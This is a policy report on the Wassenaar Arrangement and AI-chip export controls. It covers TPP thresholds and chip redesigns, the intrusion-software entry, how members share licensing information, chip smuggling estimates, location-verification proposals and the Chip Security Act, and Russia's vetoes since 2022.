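The United States wrote a separate measure for AI chips into its own rules, without waiting for Wassenaar. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The multiplication makes different number formats comparable. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give the same TPP:

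312 × 16 = 624 × 8 = 4,992

The American rule of October 2022 required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip reached 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same computing power but a slower link of 400 gigabytes per second, so it fell outside the control. Nvidia later slowed the link on its stronger H100 too and sold the result in China as the H800.

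In October 2023 the United States dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under control. It also added lower thresholds that depend on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It now controlled chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 if their density was 1.6 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density was 3.2 or more. The lower thresholds were meant to catch chips that buyers could combine in larger numbers to make up for each chip's lower performance.

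Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, 32 below the first of these lower thresholds. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, below the second threshold of 3.2.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Rule of October 2022 | Rule of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | Not controlled | Controlled |
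| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The H20 was far weaker than the H100 by this measure, so the control had an effect. But Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the standard H100, and memory speed matters a great deal for running a model, as opposed to training one. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. US policy on granting these licences has changed several times since.

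These redesigns were legal, and they are hard to prevent with any precise threshold, because publishing the threshold shows chip designers what limit to stay under. A vaguer rule would be harder to design around, but exporters and licensing officers in 42 states would interpret it differently. The practical remedy is to revise the threshold quickly. The United States took a year to close the gap that had allowed the A800, and it didn't need any other government's consent. Wassenaar's members could at best have agreed on the same correction at their next plenary, and most would then have needed several more months to put it into law.

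### The intrusion-software entry

Some goods have no obvious metric that could define them on a control list. Evans's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2009), identifies three assumptions behind international cooperation on technology controls: that governments can know whom to direct the controls against, control the transfer of technology, and define the items. In 2013, the members tested the third assumption with an entry on hacking tools.

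After the Arab uprisings of 2011, researchers and journalists reported that European companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that used them against dissidents. One such product, FinFisher, could take over a target's computer or phone. Britain proposed a control on tools of this kind, and France proposed one on equipment for monitoring internet traffic. The plenary adopted both in December 2013.

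The British proposal depended on a new term, "intrusion software", which meant software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's defences. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal course so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. They hoped this would cover the spyware vendor's control centre but not a victim who crosses a border with an infected phone.

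Security researchers objected that the same words described their own work. To prove that a flaw in a program is dangerous, a researcher often writes an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to make the program carry out outside instructions, which is very close to the definition of intrusion software. Explaining the exploit to the program's maker in another country could then count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Published information was exempt, but researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the maker has repaired it, so the exemption did not help when they needed it. Companies that test their clients' defences and multinational firms that share details of an attack between offices had similar worries.

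The EU put the entry into law at the end of 2014, but the United States held it back. In August 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would issue a separate rule on the cybersecurity items that September, but it published only a proposal, in May 2015. The proposal received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications of Japan's version of the control.

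The US government shelved its proposal and said in early 2016 that it would ask the other members to delete the control on technology. They did not agree to this at the December 2016 plenary, but a year later they narrowed the entry. They exempted technology exchanged to report and repair a vulnerability or to respond to a cyber incident, and excluded certain software for authorised updates. They also replaced the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with the narrower "command and control". The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

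Most of the researchers' complaints were about wording, and the members eventually fixed much of it. This took four years, even though hardly anyone defended requiring a licence to report a flaw. The National Academies panel had criticised COCOM in 1987 for requiring unanimity to remove an item. Wassenaar has the same problem, because a mistake stays on the list until every member agrees on how to correct it. Confidential drafting made things worse, because few of the people who would have spotted the problem saw the text before the members adopted it.

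National discretion limited the damage because it let the United States put off adopting the flawed text it had agreed to, which spared American researchers. EU governments that kept their promise had the text in their law for years. Stricter rules on implementation would have spread the error faster.

An entry for AI chips would carry less of this risk, since anyone can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet. The risk is greater for controls on software and know-how, where an engineer's ordinary email to a foreign colleague may count as an export.

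### Use beyond the membership

Although the Arrangement is slow, many other governments use its lists. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Schedule of Goods Subject to Control* (2025) cites Wassenaar and follows the same categories, with extra ones for chemical weapons materials and national additions. Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls, according to CSIS. In August 2026 Molnár said that the Arrangement held regular outreach discussions with 45 partner countries, more than its number of members. The secretariat posts the lists online for anyone to copy, and in 2025 the Arrangement held a technical briefing for non-members on the latest changes.

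His description of the lists as "a public good" is fair. Writing the technical entries takes expertise that few governments have, and one country's use of the lists does not limit another's. Shared definitions also make enforcement easier. If Dutch officials warn their counterparts in Dubai about a shipment of chips, both sides can look up much the same entry.

Copying a list is much easier than enforcing it. CSIS counts fewer than 40 countries that are willing to enforce strict export controls and nearly 150 in a "grey zone" with weak oversight. Even so, many non-members, including trading hubs such as Singapore and the Emirates, would probably adopt a new entry for AI chips in routine updates to their laws. Without such an entry, a government that wants these countries to control the chips has to persuade each of them separately.

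## Licensing exports, sharing information and catching violations

Once members have listed an item, each applies the control through its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The Arrangement has detailed rules only for what members then report to one another.

### What members report to one another

The reporting rules in the Wassenaar Arrangement's Initial Elements depend on how sensitive an item is. For an ordinary item on the Dual-Use List, a member reports its licence refusals in aggregate twice a year. This report, called a denial notification, gives the item, destination country, number of licences refused, quantity and reason, but it does not have to name the buyer.

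When a member refuses to license the export of an item on the Sensitive List or the Very Sensitive List, it reports that refusal individually, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. The report should name the buyer, the end user and any agents, give their addresses, and describe the stated use. Members also report the sensitive exports they approve, but only twice a year and in aggregate, by item, quantity and destination country.

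A separate rule covers undercutting, which means approving an export that another member has refused. A member that licenses a sensitive item must notify all the others if one of them refused "an essentially identical transaction" in the previous three years. The notice is again due within 60 days, and preferably 30, but the period starts at the approval, so the goods may have left before the notice arrives.

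Suppose a company in a non-member state orders a machine on the Sensitive List from a manufacturer in state A. On 1 March, state A refuses the licence because it suspects the company is buying for an army that is threatening neighbouring countries. State A has until 30 April to tell the other members whom it refused and why. The company then orders much the same machine from a manufacturer in state B, which has received state A's report. State B can approve the sale without consulting state A, because a notification "will not impose an obligation on other Participating States to deny similar transfers". If state B approves the sale on 10 September, it has until 9 November to notify the other members. State A can then complain and ask for details through diplomatic channels, but it cannot appeal to anyone.

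| Event | Ordinary dual-use item | Sensitive or very sensitive item |
|---|---|---|
| State A refuses the sale | Twice-yearly aggregate report, no buyer named | Individual report within 60 days, naming the buyer |
| State B approves the sale | No report | Twice-yearly aggregate report, no buyer named |
| State B's approval undercuts a refusal from the past three years | No report | Notice to all members within 60 days |

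If the machine were an ordinary dual-use item, state A would probably never learn of the sale. The rules have other gaps. They cover only exports to non-members, members report only the refusals they consider relevant to the Arrangement's purposes, and state B decides for itself whether its transaction is "essentially identical" to the one state A refused. If AI chips were added to the control list, members would make individual reports about them only if the chips also met the stricter criteria for the Sensitive List.

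Other groups of states have stricter rules. If one member of the Australia Group has refused a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving an essentially identical one. EU law requires the same of EU governments for refusals in the past three years, although they may still approve the sale if they explain why. France and Germany must therefore consult each other about such sales, but Wassenaar does not require them to consult the United States or Japan.

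The notifications still give licensing officers the names of suspicious buyers, and a government may hesitate to approve a sale if it has to report the sale to 41 others. But a notification also shows that a buyer is still looking for a seller, and a less scrupulous government could tell its own companies. Because the reports are confidential, nobody outside the governments can say which effect is larger.

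### Unlisted goods and voluntary guidelines

A control list cannot cover everything an army might use. Drones contain ordinary engines and cameras, and a military laboratory can train AI models on chips that fall just below a threshold. Governments therefore also use catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted items if officials suspect a particular end use or end user.

In 2003, Wassenaar members agreed on minimum controls for unlisted dual-use items, in a statement included in the Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018). The controls cover exports to destinations under a UN arms embargo or a regional one that the exporting state observes. If officials tell the exporter that an item may be for a military end use there, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter who already knows of the military use must tell the officials, who then decide whether to require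 a licence. Each state may define military end use for itself, but the suggested definition is use together with an item on the state's own munitions list.

This minimum would do little to control AI hardware. No UN arms embargo covers China or Russia, and either could veto one in the Security Council. A data centre that trains models for an intelligence agency may also have no connection to anything on a munitions list. Members may adopt broader catch-all controls under national law, and some have.

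The United States, for example, can direct a control at one customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security does this by sending a firm an "is informed" letter, notifying the firm that it needs a licence to ship to that customer, as Gioino explains in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). Such letters are quick to write, but officials have to decide to send them. In 2024, American investigators began examining Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips, because they suspected it of routing chips to China. Nvidia says that no such letter covered Megaspeed and that it voluntarily stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The suspicion remains an allegation, and no charges were public as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.

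The compendium also contains guidelines on good licensing and enforcement. They advise governments to confirm who the buyer is before issuing a licence, by visiting the premises if necessary, and to obtain a promise that the buyer will not re-export the goods. They also advise officials to confirm after shipment that the goods arrived, and companies to make a senior manager responsible for export controls, preferably in a unit independent of the sales department.

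This advice is sensible, and a country setting up its first licensing office could reasonably copy it. But the guidelines are not binding. Two of them include a warning that "best practices" does not necessarily mean "common practices" and that some members do not follow all of the practices. Nobody publishes the names of those members.

### Sharing secrets with a sanctioned member

The reporting system depends on members trusting every government that receives their notifications. That trust has been hard to sustain since 2022, when many members imposed sanctions on Russia, which is also a member, over its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

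Members don't have to report refusals to buyers in Russia, so the problem arises with intermediaries elsewhere. Suppose Dutch officials refuse to license a sensitive sensor for a trader in Kyrgyzstan, which is not a member, because they believe the trader buys for a Russian arms factory. Under the rules, they should send Moscow the trader's name and address and the reason for the refusal within 60 days. The factory could then switch to another trader, and Russian intelligence officers could work out part of what the Dutch knew.

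The Dutch could give a vague reason, because the required contents are only "indicative". They could also share the details with selected governments, since the enforcement guidelines allow members to exchange information about high-risk buyers bilaterally, including the results of checks before and after shipment. Members outside the closest circle of allies, such as Argentina or South Africa, would lose most from this, because their licensing officers depend more on the common system.

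A regime for AI hardware that included China would face a worse version of the same problem. Its members would mostly want to warn one another about intermediaries suspected of buying for Chinese customers, and the Chinese government would receive every warning.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

COCOM's members examined one another's exports far more closely than Wassenaar's do, but they still missed one of the best-known export violations of the Cold War. In 1982 and 1983, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, shipped four large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad for about $17 million. The machines could carve the complex curves of ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. COCOM embargoed such machines, but the two firms told their governments they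 were exporting simpler equipment, and officials in Tokyo and Oslo did not discover that this was false.

In December 1985 a former employee of a trading company involved in the sale wrote to COCOM in Paris. COCOM had no investigators, so it referred the question to Tokyo. The Japanese trade ministry asked Toshiba Machine, which denied the story, and accepted the denial. The Japanese police opened a case only in 1987, after American officials had pressed the matter and Norway had begun its own inquiry.

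The punishment in Japan was light. In 1988 a Tokyo court gave two managers suspended sentences and fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000. The chairman and the president of its parent company had resigned the year before. The time limit for prosecuting the original sale had passed, so the charges concerned later shipments. Wassenaar's enforcement guidelines now recommend time limits long enough for officials to detect and prosecute violations.

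The US Congress was much harsher. In 1988 it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and from Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years and excluded both parent companies from most federal contracts for the same period. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five and hired more licensing staff. Norway also tightened its controls.

American officials blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. But the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines were in use, so the sale can explain only part of the change.

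COCOM's veto did not help in this case because delegates in Paris could object only to sales that governments brought to them, so an exporter could avoid the veto by deceiving officials at home. An informant exposed the violation, and the penalty other firms had most reason to fear was losing American customers. Even COCOM, the stricter regime, therefore relied on the United States for much of its deterrence.

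### A regime without inspectors

Wassenaar has no inspectors or penalties, so checking whether an exported machine is still with the approved buyer is left to national governments. If a member ignores a violation by one of its firms, the others can raise it at a meeting or through their embassies. They can also restrict their own exports to that member, which they could do without the Arrangement.

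Two treaty organisations have much stronger powers than the Wassenaar Arrangement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It accounts for declared material and uses on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared chemical plants. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can also request a short-notice inspection of another, although governments have avoided using this right. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights for using chemical weapons.

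These organisations mostly inspect the states that hold the dangerous material. They do not audit suppliers' licensing decisions, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, like Wassenaar, has no inspectors. But nuclear suppliers can make IAEA inspections a condition of a sale and rely on the agency to monitor what the buyer does with the goods. Countries that export AI chips have no such agency, though some researchers have proposed a treaty that would create one. For now, these countries must rely on buyers' assurances, visits by their own officials and police investigations.

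### How many AI chips reach China illegally

Wassenaar's reports mostly cover licence refusals, which smugglers try to avoid. They buy goods where the sale is legal, or deceive the seller about the destination, and then ship the goods elsewhere. Denial notifications are therefore of little use against smuggling, and AI chips are smuggled on a large scale.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth about $510 million went to China in three weeks of spring 2025, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.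 Within two weeks, prosecutors announced a similar case involving a Thai company, as CRN reported in *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia responded that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and had received no chips from it. The allegations in both indictments are unproven.

The most detailed estimate of the total comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same power. Indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that buyers had diverted or that had gone missing by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI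 computing power in China.

In an older, lower estimate, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of around 140,000. The two estimates cover different periods and count in different units, so they can't be used to measure how fast smuggling has grown. Both also depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected.

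Trade statistics provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports. Two countries' statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced individual shipments and identified only 50 that were diverted between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million, or less than half a per cent of the Malaysian gap. These shipments passed through Vietnam, Malaysia and India, which is a Wassenaar member.

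Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that diversion happens. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also cited reports that Chinese developers use advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Smuggling figures do not include this use, because a chip that a Chinese firm rents in Malaysia can stay where its export licence allows. Controls on the movement of goods do not cover it either, so governments that want to prevent it need separate rules for cloud companies.

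### Checking where a chip is

AI chips have one advantage over milling machines for enforcement, which is that they can answer questions. In a delay-based location check, a server at a known place (a landmark) sends the chip a random challenge over the internet. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key and sends it back. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

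maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip in a Malaysian data centre responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds. Ordinary network delay can also cause a slow response, so the check can confirm that a chip is close to where it should be, but not that it is in China.

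Ansari rates the software version of this check as feasible in the near term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could run it. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years, which is tiny compared with the value of the chips.

The secret key is the weak point, because if smugglers could extract it, a device in Malaysia could respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. According to Ansari, versions that strongly resist physical tampering are still in research and development. Smugglers can also keep a chip offline, although its failure to respond could prompt an inspection. And a location check does not reveal who is using the chip, so a data centre that rents its chips to a forbidden customer would still pass.

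Other mechanisms could monitor or restrict how chips are used, but they are less mature. A meter on the chip could count its operations and help show whether someone had trained a model above an agreed size. The H100 has counters of this kind, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and owners can access them through the chip's firmware. Secure meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years for chip companies to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Cryptographic proof of what a chip has computed also needs more research. Engineers could in principle design chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence, but many governments would refuse to give a foreign power an off-switch for their data centres.

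Ansari proposes that inspections between states follow the IAEA's standard that tampering should leave evidence, even if nobody can make it impossible. That seems a reasonable aim for exporters too, because a licensing officer who can tell that somebody has opened a chip's casing knows which customer to ask about it.

### The Chip Security Act

As of 5 December 2026, no American law required location checks, but Congress was close to passing one. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and plan to attach it, along with two other chip bills, to the annual defence bill. The Chinese government objected to the plan in July, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves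 to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed and that the final text could appear within days.

The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that firms export or re-export. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The department could choose a location signal, an on-site audit or a statement from the company, so the law could produce a strict system or little more than extra paperwork.

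The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account, but it is consistent with Ansari's assessment of the software version.

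*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out a simpler flaw in the audits. The committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced, so a buyer who knew the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand. Surprise visits by American officials would also need the consent of the country where the chips are, and the bill cannot compel Malaysia or Singapore to give it.

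## How Russia has blocked decisions since 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members can tighten its reporting rules or add AI chips to its lists only if all 42 governments agree. Russia has blocked several proposed additions, including some on semiconductors, since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

### What the public evidence amounts to

Members keep their deliberations "in strict confidence", according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, so no public record shows who objected to which proposal. The chair issues a statement after each plenary, and none of the four statements from 2022 to 2025 mentions a blocked proposal. This omission is weak evidence that no proposals were blocked, because members negotiate the wording and Russia would have to approve any description of its own conduct.

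The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), the most official account, states that Russia "is reported to be hampering the adoption of new controls" in Wassenaar, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and has reportedly blocked important controls on emerging technologies in Wassenaar. The Commission had reason to write "reported", because the EU has no seat in Wassenaar. For the claim about emerging technologies, it cites only Kevin Wolf's 2023 testimony to a US Senate committee. Wolf, a trade lawyer, had run export controls at the US Commerce Department until 2017, so he was not present for these negotiations either. Still, 26 EU governments sit in the plenary, and the Commission is unlikely to have published the claim in a paper addressed to them if it expected them to dispute it.

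SIPRI's yearbooks have become more direct about Russia's role in blocking decisions. In *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, Maletta, Héau and colleagues wrote that the three regimes to which Russia belongs had difficulty reaching consensus on key decisions in 2023. They linked this to the war but did not accuse any member of vetoing decisions. SIPRI's chapter of the same name on 2025 blames "a Russian veto" for Wassenaar's failure to agree on several additions. In June 2026, SIPRI's Bromley and Maletta called Russia's vetoes arguably the most significant challenge facing the regimes.

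These accounts agree, but they probably draw on the same small circle of officials, so they shouldn't count as fully independent. They establish that Russia has blocked additions and roughly which technologies were involved. They do not give the number of vetoes, the wording of the proposals or the names of any other members that objected.

Russia's motives can also only be inferred. Most makers of advanced chips already refuse to sell to Russia because of sanctions, so a new Wassenaar entry would have little effect on direct sales. It might affect indirect sales more, because trading hubs such as the United Arab Emirates copy the Wassenaar lists into their own law and would in time require licences for goods that Russian buyers obtain there. Russia may also be retaliating, or withholding its consent in the hope of getting something in return.

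### Counting the changes

The changes that members did agree on are public and give a rough measure of the effect. The table counts new entries on the Dual-Use List and leaves out the Munitions List, notes, definitions and revised thresholds. The 2018 figure comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2018). The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from the EU's line-by-line accounts of updates to its own list, *Summary of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2023* (2023) and *Summary of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2024* (2024), which list the regime behind each change. The next EU summary, *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), does not, so for 2024 the table counts only the addition that also appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024).

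| Plenary | New dual-use entries | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | Microwave transistors, signal generators, software that restores computers after a disruption, masks for making optical sensors, aircraft that launch spacecraft |
| 2022 | 2 | Electric motors for submarines, supersonic flight technology |
| 2023 | 1 | Iodine pentafluoride, a reactive chemical |
| 2024 | 1 | A process for making metal powders used in 3D printing |
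| 2025 | None announced | Updates to existing entries only |

Between the first two rows of the table, in December 2019, members agreed on several controls that the United States put into law the following October through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2020). They issued no new list in 2020. In December 2021, two months before the invasion, they agreed on the controls on chip-design software and three other technologies in the bureau's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). Russia could also have blocked the 2019 and 2021 decisions but did not.

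The fall from five entries in 2018 to one or two could be chance, because five is already a small number and a single year is a poor baseline. The content of the changes is better evidence. In December 2022 members made dozens of changes to the electronics category, all of them editorial or corrections to cross-references. Elsewhere on the list they relaxed some controls, for example by raising the threshold for software used to develop or produce powerful computers from 15 to 24 weighted teraflops. Even the new entry on supersonic technology was partly a relocation because, according to the Federal Register, the United States had previously controlled some of the same technology under another entry.

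Russia has not blocked every semiconductor control, but the one that passed, in 2023, has little to do with AI. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) mentions new controls on equipment for making "certain electronic components". In the EU's summary, this appears as one added word, "oxygen", in the entry on machines that grow crystal layers. The addition extended the controls to machines for growing gallium oxide. Gallium oxide is a promising material for power electronics, but AI processors are made of silicon.

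By 2025 the chair no longer reported any new controls. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's statement for that year, members updated or clarified entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. This maintenance is useful because laser makers and survey companies need accurate entries, and items that no longer matter should come off the list. Changes to the Munitions List have been similarly modest, and the UK government's *NTE 2025/13* (2025) calls the ones it put into British law "routine technical updates".

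### What did not pass

Bromley and Maletta report that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, but that members used it to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing. National governments and the EU later adopted such controls. The EU's 2025 update of its control list is therefore a rough inventory of what the plenary could not pass. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025), the update covers risks that EU states agreed to address but on which the regimes could not agree unanimously.

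The EU gave these items a separate series of codes, with a 5 as the first of the three digits after the letter. The 2025 summary lists 23 new entries in that series, 18 of them in electronics. They cover lithography machines, dry etching and deposition equipment, masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, and technology for developing gate-all-around transistors. Others cover quantum computers, 3D printers, and computers that contain certain listed chips. In September 2026 the EU added more, including some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting masks, according to The Brussels Times.

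The inventory does not show that members formally proposed all 23 items at Wassenaar, or that Russia objected to each one. But the table shows that members added only four entries to the shared Dual-Use List over four plenaries, while a single EU update added 23 entries that the list lacked. The missing entries are also the ones that matter most for making AI processors. They include some etching tools, a decade after members removed one class of etching equipment from the shared list.

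In January 2024 the European Commission noted that the EU had no legal means of adopting uniform controls independently of the multilateral export control regimes, except in very limited areas such as surveillance technology. A single Russian objection in the Wassenaar Arrangement could therefore leave a gap in the common control list of all 27 EU states.

Admitting new members also requires Russia's consent. Montenegro, which joined NATO in 2017 and has aligned itself with EU sanctions on Russia, applied for membership, and Russia has reportedly blocked the application. In every statement since 2022, the chair has said only that members "reviewed the progress of current membership applications". The practical loss to Montenegro is modest, because it can copy the control lists without permission, but it doesn't receive denial notifications or have a say in drafting the lists. Excluding a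 state that supplied something important for AI would do more harm, both to that state and to the members.

The next test is the December 2026 plenary, chaired by South Korea in the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary year. No outcome was public as of 5 December, and the current lists are still those agreed in December 2025. The Netherlands, ASML's home state, chairs the Experts Group, but the chair cannot override an objection.

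### How much of this is Russia's doing

Wassenaar was slow long before 2022. CSIS estimates that adding a technology takes up to three years, so a proposal drafted in 2022 might not have passed until 2025 even if Russia had supported it. Bromley and Maletta also note that negotiations over additions are often lengthy even without a Russian veto.

The pandemic made this worse. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the 2022 plenary was the first since 2019. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021) shows that the 2019 list remained current through 2020. Specialists had fewer chances to meet and work through technical drafts, which may partly explain why so little was ready by December 2022. But the pandemic is a poor explanation for 2024 and 2025, and members had agreed on chip-design software while it was still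 going on.

American disengagement is a more recent factor. According to SIPRI, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments in March 2025. The United States has long been one of the main sources of proposals, including the formula for rating computers, so its absence would slow the work even if every other member cooperated. But the difficulties began well before 2025, and the Biden administration, in office until that January, actively supported the export control regimes.

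A comparison between regimes gives some idea of what Russia's seat changes. The EU's summary for 2024 shows the new entries that each regime contributed in the preceding months:

| Regime | New entries | Russia a member? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 4 | Yes, and so is China |
| Australia Group | 2 | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1 | Yes |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 0 | Yes |

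Russia and China both allowed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to add four entries on plants and components for separating hydrogen isotopes to make heavy water for reactors. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they fit the view that Russia objects selectively rather than blocking every addition on principle. Russia has its own reasons to keep nuclear weapons technology scarce, but no comparable reason to help other countries restrict chips and quantum computers, which its own industry would like to buy.

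After the proposals failed, many members quickly put very similar controls into their own law. This is the best evidence that the proposals failed for political reasons, because members could not have acted so quickly if the drafts had been technically immature. A member must have been withholding consensus on text that most were ready to apply. SIPRI identifies that member as Russia, and no competing account has much support. Wassenaar has long been slow, but Russia's veto is the most likely reason the main chip and quantum proposals did not pass.

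Russia may not have been the only reluctant member, though. A government that dislikes a proposal doesn't need to object if it knows that Russia will. It can avoid a quarrel with the United States and let Russia take the blame. Nobody outside the plenary can tell how common this is. Members with few chip firms, or with close commercial ties to China, would be the most likely to do it. If Russia left, some of the blocked proposals would probably pass, but members that had stayed quiet might object to others.

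### A right under the rules

The Initial Elements do not limit the grounds on which a member may withhold consensus, so they do not support the claim, made in some writing on AI governance, that Russia's blocking is non-compliance with the Arrangement. The European Commission describes Russia as holding veto power "like any other member". Other members used the same power in 2016, when they declined to delete the intrusion-software technology control.

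Members have published a revised list after every plenary since 2022, and Russia agreed to each revision. Had Russia refused every change on principle, it could be argued that it was undermining a process it had accepted, since the Initial Elements provide for regular review of the lists to keep up with technology.

In SIPRI's account of 2025, North Korea exported arms to Russia in violation of a UN embargo. But the central Wassenaar commitments concern what members export, so they do not clearly cover Russia's buying of embargoed weapons or its invasion of Ukraine, another member. The founders seem not to have planned for a member becoming the main military threat to the others.

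Russia is using the rules as written when it blocks decisions, so inspectors and penalties would make no difference. To prevent the same problem, the founders of a regime for AI hardware would have to choose a different decision rule.

### Why the others cannot expel Russia

The Initial Elements contain no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. The other 41 governments could try to add one, but an amendment requires consensus, so Russia would have to agree to the rule that removed it. They also cannot declare that Russia's vote does not count without abandoning the text on which the Arrangement is based.

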